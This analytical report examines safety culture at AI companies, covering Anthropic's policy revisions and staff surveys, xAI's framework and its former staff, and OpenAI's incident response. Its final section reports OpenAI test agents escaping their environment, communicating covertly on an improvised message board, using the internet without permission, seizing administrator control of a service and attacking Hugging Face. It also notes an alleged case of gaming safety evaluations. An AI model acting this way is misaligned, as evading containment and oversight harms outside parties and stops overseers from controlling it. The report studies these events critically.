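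The timing partly supports both sides. Karnofsky began to push for the change in February 2025, before Anthropic had activated ASL-3, so the rewrite was not a sudden response to one inconvenient model. But a promise to stop matters most when a company has strong reasons not to stop, and Anthropic withdrew this one because its leaders expected to face that situation. Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly, on its own, because of such a policy. For a year, the adviser who worked most closely on the policy thought its best-known commitment was a mistake, while the commitment stayed in the published text. An auditor in 2025 would have found a responsible officer in place and the ASL-3 safeguards running, but would have had no way to discover Karnofsky's view.

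Frequent revision makes it harder for staff to know what the policy requires. Anthropic published four versions in the policy's first 29 months, then five more between February and July 2026, up to version 3.4. Most of the recent changes were small clarifications, but an employee who read the policy in March would have had outdated knowledge of it by the summer.

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic announced a pause anyway. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pre-training its next leading model by at least six weeks so that engineers could build better safeguards (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. OpenAI announced a similar delay within hours. Around the time Anthropic rewrote the policy, Semafor reported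 that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

So a company can pause without a rule that requires it, at least for six weeks and when its main rival does the same. But a discretionary pause cannot motivate staff in advance. Under the old policy, product managers knew roughly which safeguards they needed before a launch. They cannot work towards avoiding a pause when its conditions depend only on the chief executive's judgement.

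### One goal from target to result

The Roadmap is easier to check than the pause was because its goals have dates. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of each finished or abandoned goal beside its reported result.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Original target | Result Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
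| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no follow-up goal set |
| Publish proposals for AI regulation | 1 July 2026 | Considered met by 8 July |
| Check systematically that Claude's training fits its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired 19 October |
| Build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that outperforms outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |

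The last of these is the most ambitious and the easiest to measure. Anthropic pays outsiders through bug bounties to find ways past its safeguards, known as jailbreaks, and hundreds of people have taken part. In February, it set out to build its own method for finding jailbreaks that would work at least as well as all the participants combined, though it was only moderately confident of success.

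Staff built an automated system and compared it with bounties that had run between April and September. They compared the system's best result with the best human submission on eight questions about biological weapons, for each of three generations of classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal met almost three months early.

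This result is impressive but does not quite match the goal. The goal also covered chemical weapons, which the reported comparison does not. In addition, the goal was for the system to outperform the participants collectively, but the contests compared it with the best single submission on each question. If outsiders had found 50 small holes and the system had found one large one, the system would have won the contest, but Anthropic would still need the outsiders to find the 50 small ones. Anthropic designed, ran and graded the test itself, and has promised to publish more detail.

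As part of its goal about Claude's principles, Anthropic had promised to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, a public document about the character it wants the model to have. Staff did so, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. They also tested their own methods less thoroughly than planned. Dropping a check that finds nothing can be sensible, but it can be a mistake if the check exists to catch something rare. After only a few runs that find nothing, staff have little evidence of which is the case.

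According to Anthropic (2026), all full-time staff receive an unredacted copy of the Roadmap, so they can at least find out what the company has promised. Three of the Roadmap's remaining goals on security and misuse are not due until 2027. The largest is a long list of internal security improvements, of which the company aims to complete "a strong majority".

### What staff believe

In the spring of 2023, a few months before the first version of the policy, the reporter Kevin Roose visited Anthropic for The New York Times. It had about 150 employees. He read from his old notes in NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026), in which he had called Anthropic "the most worried company I have covered" and found nothing fake or cynical in its anxiety. The company's one businessman told him that the business existed to pay for the research. (Roose's co-host is engaged to an Anthropic employee.)

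Ivan Vendrov, who worked there in a junior role at about the same time, shared the worry but not the confidence in the company's response. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* summarises his memoir. He thought the company was prioritising products such as automated customer support, and doubted that its approach to safety would work for more powerful models. He could never win an argument with his colleagues because they were so persuasive, but he still felt they were not doing what mattered. He reconstructed much of this from memory and warns readers that it does not describe the whole company.

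Neither account is much evidence of what the company is like today. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by November 2026, so even if nobody had left, those who worked there when Roose visited would be under 3% of the staff. Almost everyone else joined a company that already had a famous safety policy and a reputation for caution.

Anthropic tries to hire people who share its concerns. Mint's *Mission vs profit at Anthropic*, which summarises a report by Axios, describes interviews that test whether candidates put the mission above profit. One applicant recalled a scenario in which safety concerns crashed the company's stock. Another wrote that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Two former employees dispute that Anthropic asks this question. Whatever the wording, such interviews record candidates' espoused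 theory, and they do so unreliably, because some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching and a well-coached candidate will express devotion to the mission whether or not they feel it.

Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had at times struggled to maintain its concern for safety as it grew. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision and had sought to show that a careful developer could also succeed commercially. Amodei made a similar case to Calvin. He conceded that the company had handled some matters badly, and listed decisions that had cost it money, including withholding its Mythos models from general release from February to June 2026 while it strengthened safeguards against cyberattacks.

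*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years because he thought that neither the company nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Unusually, two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he said (Fortune, 2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

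All of these witnesses are selected in some way. People who resign in protest are unhappier than those who stay, and a reporter invited by a company mostly meets people it is glad to introduce. Five percent of Anthropic's staff is about 265 people. That many employees who had lost faith in its approach to safety could more than supply every article about disillusionment, and that many who still had faith could each meet a visiting reporter on a different working day for a year, whatever the other 95% thought. Money also affects who speaks. Nearly all the staff are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, and much of that wealth depends on the company's shares.

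Hubinger's testimony is harder to dismiss, because he still works at Anthropic and what he said was unlikely to help the company. But he risked less than he might have at another company. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks, so an employee who says the same is not contradicting the company. His remark that the company had no plan for superintelligence went beyond that warning.

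These witnesses mostly discussed how dangerous AI is and whether the company is sincere, and said little about the Responsible Scaling Policy itself. Someone can sincerely fear AI without wanting the company to stop. The Week quotes a former employee who said that many colleagues think it is responsible for Anthropic to acquire more power because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. If people think a more reckless company will build superintelligence if Anthropic does not, they have a reason to oppose a pause, and the more they fear the technology, the stronger that reason is. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about much of the danger, but only one of them resigned.

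## What AI company staff say when they are asked

Surveys and interviews can reach staff who have neither resigned nor gone to reporters. At least three times between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic asked small groups of its staff how capable its models were. It used the answers to help judge whether a model had crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outside researchers have interviewed staff at several companies. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees signed a public letter about the pace of AI development.

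### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, a model crossed one of the policy's thresholds if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. The company tested for this with research tasks, such as making machine-learning code run faster. A model that failed these tasks clearly could not do the job. By late 2025, Anthropic's models were roughly reaching the pass marks, but this was weak evidence that they could do the job, because a junior researcher also has to manage weeks of ill-defined work and cooperate with other people. Anthropic therefore asked its own researchers and engineers whether the models could do it.

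For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its programming tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work and then said whether it could completely automate a junior researcher. Anthropic had decided beforehand to conclude that the model had not crossed this threshold if fewer than half said yes and their median estimate of the model's boost to their productivity was below threefold. This rule was lenient, since Anthropic could have reached that conclusion even if eight of the 18 had said yes. None of them thought the model had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats.

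The survey mattered more for Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic based its decision "primarily" on it, according to the model's system card. This time Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. It set no pass mark for the survey, which asked 16 staff whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that manages a model's work).

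Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more worrying answers. Several had contradicted themselves, for example by also saying the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or, on reflection, became more pessimistic about the model's abilities. Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

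| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Staff surveyed | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Thought it could already replace a junior researcher | 0 | 2 at first | 1 |
| Gave it an even or better chance within three months | Not reported | 3 at first | 4 |
| Follow-up | None reported | With the five above | None |
| Weight in the decision | One of several inputs | Main basis | Supporting evidence |

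### How much sixteen answers can establish

Suppose that a share p of Anthropic's technical staff would have said yes. The chance that 16 people drawn at random would all say no is (1 − p)^16. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

So even if we accept the count of zero, up to about 17% of technical staff might have disagreed, based on the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. This calculation assumes a random sample, but Anthropic didn't choose the 16 people at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

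Five of the 16 original answers were yes, which gives a usual two-sided 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 59%. From those answers alone, Anthropic could not have said whether most of its technical staff expected the model to be able to replace a junior colleague within three months. Its conclusion therefore depended heavily on five follow-up conversations.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey that Anthropic relied on in that report. Its most serious criticism of the questionnaire is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 staff had thought there was a 40% chance, Anthropic would still have recorded 16 noes. That would be a poor basis for the company's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

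METR also thought the wording might have led staff towards reassuring answers. Staff read at the start of the questionnaire that the company would use it to decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and the label above the key question described abilities "that we don't expect to see". One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. METR therefore considered "0 of 16" inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

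Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Following up was reasonable, because some of the answers were inconsistent, but if two of the 11 who said no had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but an employee may still find it awkward to defend an alarming answer to the colleagues who will use it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, raising a similar worry about groupthink and professional pressure.

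Staff may also be wrong about what a model can do for them. METR is sceptical of such estimates because of its own experiments. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 19% slower. Models have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The survey probably gave the right answer, then, but METR needed other evidence to know that. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review and did not use it.)

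By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had replaced the threshold with a much higher one. A model now had to be able to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic still surveyed 18 staff about junior researchers. It suspected that the five more worrying answers would soften if it talked to the respondents, as had happened before, but it did not follow up with them. It based its decision mainly on the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how their work was going.

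Anthropic said the survey results were consistent with the model being unable to replace a junior researcher. Mowshowitz objected that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out that it could, which the results did not do. His logic is right, although a model that could replace only junior staff would not have met the new threshold.

These surveys measured what staff believed about a model, not about the policy. They are better evidence of how the framework is used, because a few dozen employees supplied judgements that went directly into a decision under it, and the people who made the decision knew what those employees had said.

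The February survey also tested staff's knowledge by accident. Its title referred to ASL-4, the next level of safeguards in the policy, yet some of the five respondents had the wrong threshold in mind. This may be partly because the question did not use the policy's own wording. Anthropic has not said whether the other 11 had the right one in mind.

### What staff have told outsiders

In March 2024 Gladstone AI published a report on AI risks that the US State Department had commissioned. The company had spoken with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that one employee described their company as lax about safety and unwilling to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain the very capable AI it expected to build soon. Many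 of these people had considered speaking out publicly but expected to lose their influence over decisions if they did.

The report gives a sense of worried insiders' concerns, but it can't show how common those concerns were. Gladstone's chief executive described the project as a clearing house for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, so employees without such doubts had no reason to take part. The interviews also took place too early to reveal much about safety frameworks, because only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the four companies, had published one by then, and OpenAI's was three months old.

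One claim does bear on frameworks. A person described as having direct knowledge of one company's practices thought the company was gaming its safety evaluations by adjusting models to pass questions it knew in advance. This would be a deliberate form of means-ends decoupling. But the claim is one unnamed person's judgement of an unnamed company, and outsiders cannot check it.

A more recent study gives a more favourable picture. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including seven current and four former employees of leading AI companies. All seven current employees said that colleagues regularly discussed the possibility of AI improving itself and that their companies encouraged these discussions. One had been impressed that "leaders are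 aware of these worries and talk openly about them". Academics in the study, by contrast, described a culture in which such talk invited scepticism.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 took part, ten of whom came through personal networks and referrals. People who think a lot about AI risk were probably more likely to accept. Seven employees are also too few to represent companies with thousands of staff.

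Both accounts could be accurate. Gladstone's sources were mostly worried about how incentives affected managers' decisions, while the later interviewees praised how freely their leaders talked. Open discussion of a danger is valuable, but it doesn't commit anyone to act, as when NASA's engineers openly discussed the erosion of the shuttle's O-rings for years before the Challenger accident.

Field and colleagues also asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. The thresholds in safety frameworks are limits of this kind, so the answers are rare evidence of what some staff think of the basic idea. One current employee argued that any threshold fixed today could look "pretty silly" in hindsight, when a model passes it and nothing much happens. Another thought verifying compliance would be a nightmare. A former employee was more favourable,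 calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

These staff were discussing rules in general, and may feel differently about their own company's framework. But staff who think fixed thresholds are crude are unlikely to protest when their company revises one. They might see the change as an overdue correction, even if an outside critic saw the company getting out of a promise.

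### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing development, but they did not ask the government to slow development yet.

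Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers the next day, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total later reached nearly 1,400, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. On the evening of publication, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the number of signers with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who had signed |
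|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, because LinkedIn listed more Anthropic employees in July than the company had in November, and some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind. The shares are also a poor guide to how opinion differs between companies, because Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or more of them may have heard about the letter in time.

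Most people at every company did not sign. Some probably disagreed or never saw it. Others may have thought it too weak, as did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants AI development to stop. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either current security problems or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and justified, because it allowed more people to sign. Because of that ambiguity, readers also can't tell from a signature which of these risks the signer had in mind.

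Signing was fairly safe at the companies with the most signers, because Amodei signed and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Some employees may even have felt that their bosses expected them to sign. Yet 267 of the 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, were anonymous in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day. They may have feared their employers or strangers on the internet, or just disliked publicity.

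A week before the letter, the public had learned that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Safety climate can change within weeks, so the letter may partly reflect how staff felt in an alarming month.

Seventy signers in the saved copy added comments, which varied widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, had both signed, so a signature does not show whether someone thinks their employer is acting responsibly.

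A few comments describe the companies themselves. Hadfield described seeing the pace of AI pressure companies to cut corners on safety. Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, wrote that safety got well-intentioned but brief attention before everyone went back to racing. Their colleague Francesca Surraco thought the risks "too consequential to be left to voluntary industry commitments alone". All three criticized the industry that pays them under their own names, which makes the criticism more credible, but they are three people out of more than a thousand.

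The letter does not mention safety frameworks, but the more than one thousand employees who signed it agreed that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A halt clause is a promise to slow down alone, so many of the signers may doubt that one would hold. The letter doesn't establish that they do, because someone can acknowledge the pressure and still expect their own company to resist it.

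### The questions that are still missing

Anthropic's surveys, the two sets of interviews and the letter contain a good deal about how staff view AI and its dangers. They don't include counts of how many employees can state a threshold in their company's framework, or how many expect their company to delay a valuable model that crossed one. Anthropic recorded the judgements of the people it surveyed about the framework's use, but there is no measure of how often the framework affects decisions elsewhere in the company.

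These things would be fairly easy to measure. A company could ask 100 randomly chosen employees whether they expect it to keep to its halt clause, and if they all replied, the result would usually be within about ten percentage points of the figure for the whole staff. A European code of practice already suggests anonymous surveys on whether staff understand their company's framework. A survey about the halt clause would also need to be anonymous, because an employee who doubts that management would stop a launch is unlikely to admit it if they can be identified. Anthropic knew who its 16 respondents were, which allowed it to go back to five of them.

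## xAI: a published framework and the accounts of former staff

Anthropic's staff surveys were small, but outsiders know even less about what staff think at xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok. xAI has published a safety framework, but two former employees have told reporters that safety work there is dead or absent. If they are right, xAI is a clear case of policy-practice decoupling, in which a company does not follow its written policy. A third former employee, who has since sued, gives a more complicated account.

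### From the draft to the final framework

xAI was one of the companies that promised governments a framework at the Seoul summit. It published a draft in February 2025 and said a final version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline, and on 9 July it released Grok 4 with neither a final framework nor a model card, as xAI calls its system cards. Both appeared in August.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the missing card as an example of poor follow-through, because xAI had committed to sharing its test results. xAI could reply that its framework was still a draft. The missing card does not prove that nobody ran the tests, but without it the public could not check.

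The final version was weaker than the draft in several ways. The February draft committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version said only that xAI "may" give approved outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency became "we may notify". The final version also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, xAI's newest model at the time, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity.

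Barkett and colleagues suggested that companies drifting away from safety would make their language more permissive, and xAI's language did become more permissive. But a company may also change a draft threshold because it was wrong, for example because a test turned out to be too easy. xAI gave no clear reasons for its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding a constraint. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it dropped its commitment to pause.

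xAI has revised its framework since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists it among five companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, still found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. An xAI evaluator could therefore know the framework by heart, follow it faithfully and have no grounds in it for stopping a launch.

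### What former staff have said

In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI. Around the same time, at least 11 engineers and two cofounders announced that they were leaving. The Verge then published *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, in which a former employee said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. That person added that Musk was deliberately making Grok less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship.

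All three articles cited the same two unnamed sources. Both had left xAI, at least one of them before that month's departures, as TechCrunch noted in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*.

The company's new structure fits their description. Musk told staff that xAI would have four main groups, one each for the Grok chatbot and voice technology, video, coding, and MacroHard, a business that builds AI agents. None of the groups was named for safety, and Oreskovic (2026), in *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus*, reports that Musk gave "speed of execution" as the reason for the new structure.

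Musk replied to the criticism with "Everyone's job is safety", according to the headline of MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). Many well-run organisations would agree that every engineer should think about safety, but when it is everyone's job, people may assume that someone else has done it. Some of the work also needs specialists, because an engineer who cares about safety but has no training in biology can't judge whether Grok's answer would help someone grow anthrax.

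The third former employee, Devin Kim, gave his name. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed on 9 June, alleges that xAI fired him for raising concerns about safety. Kim joined in April 2024, when the company had about 30 employees. Before accepting the job, he asked to speak to its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks. He says that from December 2024 he complained repeatedly that safety had too little staff time and money.

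In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved full-time to xAI's safety team. He says he helped collect data on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and found that Grok systematically discriminated against certain racial groups. He sent a report to the legal department and later presented his findings to Musk. Jimmy Ba, his supervisor and an xAI cofounder, dismissed him on 15 September, shortly before a planned demonstration of this work. Kim says most of the safety team left afterwards.

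xAI had a safety team in the summer of 2025. Norman Mu, who led safety work there, wrote in a farewell post that the team had produced xAI's first official framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. "Zero safety whatsoever" is therefore a poor description of 2025, though it may be closer to the truth for early 2026, after Mu, Kim and most of their colleagues had left.

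The accounts also disagree about Musk. The anonymous source blamed him for loosening Grok's restrictions, whereas Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored his instructions. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that European law required, and that Musk had to intervene. Both accounts could be partly right, because a chief executive can want both the legally required tests and a chatbot that refuses less. Kim himself attributes the Hitler posts to clumsy instructions intended to correct Grok's supposed bias, and says Musk wanted the model to reject anything he saw as "woke". Presenting himself as carrying out Musk's wishes also helps Kim's case.

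*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) describes Ba as having led xAI's research and safety efforts until he left in February 2026. Kim alleges that Ba told colleagues "AI safety is useless" and said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. If that is true, an auditor would have learned almost nothing from being told that a senior executive was responsible for safety.

These are one side's allegations. Kim is seeking damages, partly for shares that he says xAI fired him to avoid giving. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) notes that he now runs an AI safety think tank and that he sued days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public. Still, Kim's account is easier to check than the anonymous ones because he gives dates and names people who could contradict him, including Hendrycks, who he says argued against the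 dismissal by phone while it was happening.

Kim's complaint never mentions xAI's framework, although the company published it while he was on the safety team. This may be because the statutes he relies on protect employees who report illegal conduct, which gave his lawyers little reason to cite a company policy. But the two anonymous sources aren't reported to have mentioned the framework either. Mu's post shows that the people who wrote it were proud of it. None of these accounts describes anyone at xAI using the framework to make a decision.

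### What two outside assessments measure

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They graded only the text. In their revised results, the totals range from 8% to 34%, and xAI gets 16%. It has the lowest score for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring, but the second-highest for culture, behind Anthropic.

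The Future of Life Institute tried to grade what companies do as well as what they write. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, including incidents, scores on safety benchmarks and the treatment of whistleblowers. The two assessments differ most on xAI and Google DeepMind.

| What was graded | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text: tone set by leaders | 50% | 50% | 10% |
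| Framework text: risk culture | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Framework text: encouragement to speak up | 75% | 90% | 0% |
| Framework text: total for all 65 criteria | 16% | 34% | 20% |
| Index: safety frameworks | D | B- | C |
| Index: governance and accountability | F | B | C- |
| Index: overall | F | C+ | C |

xAI earned its marks for culture cheaply. It got half marks for tone partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", and half marks for risk culture by saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Its 75% for speaking up came from a promise to protect whistleblowers.

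Google DeepMind scored zero on speaking up because its framework makes no promise about it. Google has had reporting channels and rules against retaliation for years, but they are in other documents, which Stelling and colleagues did not grade. A company with long-established procedures may not think to repeat them in a new framework, and a young company can quickly copy good wording from its competitors.

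xAI published its promise to whistleblowers in August 2025, and Kim says the company fired him for raising concerns the next month. If a court agrees with him, the promise failed almost immediately. xAI's score would stay at 75%, because the wording would be the same.

Stelling and colleagues warn about this themselves. They say their method may overrate companies that promise a lot and do little, and underrate those that do more than they write down. They also have a good reason to grade the text, which is that outsiders can't hold a company to a practice it has never described. And the culture scores hardly affect the totals. Culture makes up 10% of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so xAI's 58% for culture contributes

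0.58 × 0.10 × 0.25 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

of its 16%. The scores mislead only if someone reads "risk culture: 50%" as a measurement of how xAI's staff behave.

The index comes closer to describing practice, but it depends on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six days before Kim filed his complaint. xAI was one of four companies that did not answer its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The graders could not have distinguished a small team that never spoke publicly from no team. The silence still counts slightly against xAI, because a company with an impressive safety team would have had good reason to describe it.

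Axios also points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. This probably made the grades harsher for every company, but it doesn't easily explain why xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Grok's public failures may have contributed to the fall. Before the index came out, people had used Grok to make more than a million sexualised images, some of them of real women and children. Those failures are strong evidence about xAI's everyday safeguards but weaker evidence about its framework, which mainly covers dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

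### Adopted for show, or still being staffed?

A company that intended to follow its framework but had not yet hired enough people would look much like one that only wanted to publish a document, because both would miss deadlines, publish model cards late and run too few tests. Outsiders can tell them apart more easily by watching what happens over the following year. If xAI had been building the capacity to meet its commitments, its safety team should have grown after August 2025, but by Kim's account most of the team left. xAI may have replaced those people since, but Musk's reply suggests that he saw no need for a separate team.

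The staff who produced the framework seem to have taken it seriously, so "adopted for show" does not quite fit either. A small team can write such a document in earnest while executives value it mainly because governments asked for one. Once that team leaves, nobody remains who will argue for the framework in a launch meeting, even though it is still on the website.

The dates on xAI's internal test reports would help show how much the framework mattered. If staff finished the reports before executives chose a launch date, the results could have affected the choice. A launch that xAI delayed or changed because of a test result would be stronger evidence. The closest example in Kim's account is the coding model, but the rules in that case were European law. Musk also had to enforce them himself, and a company can't rely on its chief executive to notice every skipped test.

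Kim's lawsuit could make some of these records public, as accident investigations did for NASA and BP. If the case reaches discovery, his lawyers can demand the report he sent to the legal department, the messages about the coding model and whatever Ba wrote about the dismissal. They could also learn whether anyone in those discussions mentioned the framework. If the two sides settle before then, the documents will probably stay private.

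## OpenAI in summer 2026: warning signs that did not reach those in charge

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the agents were doing until it was over. OpenAI published some of the dates itself, while outsiders may need a lawsuit to learn who at xAI overruled whom, and when.

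### Eight weeks of decisions

OpenAI gave the dates on 26 August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and in a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had intended the agents to work separately, many of them without internet access. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others on an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say which team it was or whom the team told.

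On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can attack software, and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity became so heavy that an internal service failed. The next day, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt it. On 6 July they told the service's supplier about the flaw. But the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered that the agents were communicating. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. The agents found a new way to exchange messages the next day, and the break-in happened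 between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attacker had reached any of its data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, about activity in the company's own systems. Staff investigated, compared their findings with Hugging Face's evidence on 20 July, and realised that the attacker was probably their own models. OpenAI stopped the evaluations and announced its involvement on 21 July.

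The three alerts came on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July (the day after Independence Day) and Sunday 19 July. On-call staff may have had fewer colleagues to consult at the weekend, though OpenAI does not mention staffing as a cause.

OpenAI had given a somewhat different impression three weeks earlier, at the Black Hat security conference. Fortune (2026) reported from OpenAI's presentation that the company discovered the messages in early July and took away the agents' ability to post them. In the August summary, OpenAI says the message board was cleared as a side effect of the repairs. Both versions could be true if the responders knew about the messages and their leaders did not. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff did not realise the models had broken out "for a second time" until Hugging Face announced the attack, which suggests that some of them already knew about the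 first.

### What outsiders could check

The technical report barely explains why employees acted as they did. OpenAI describes the on-call staff's decision in one sentence, writing that they "advised" that stopping the evaluation was not required. "Advised" suggests that someone else had the final say, but OpenAI does not identify that person or give the staff's reasons.

OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how much it was at fault. The company writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary, published the same day, it writes that they "should have". OpenAI admits only in the summary that somebody fell short of a standard, and it doesn't specify that standard in either document.

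OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers and examined about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought. OpenAI limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from what they wrote. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text.

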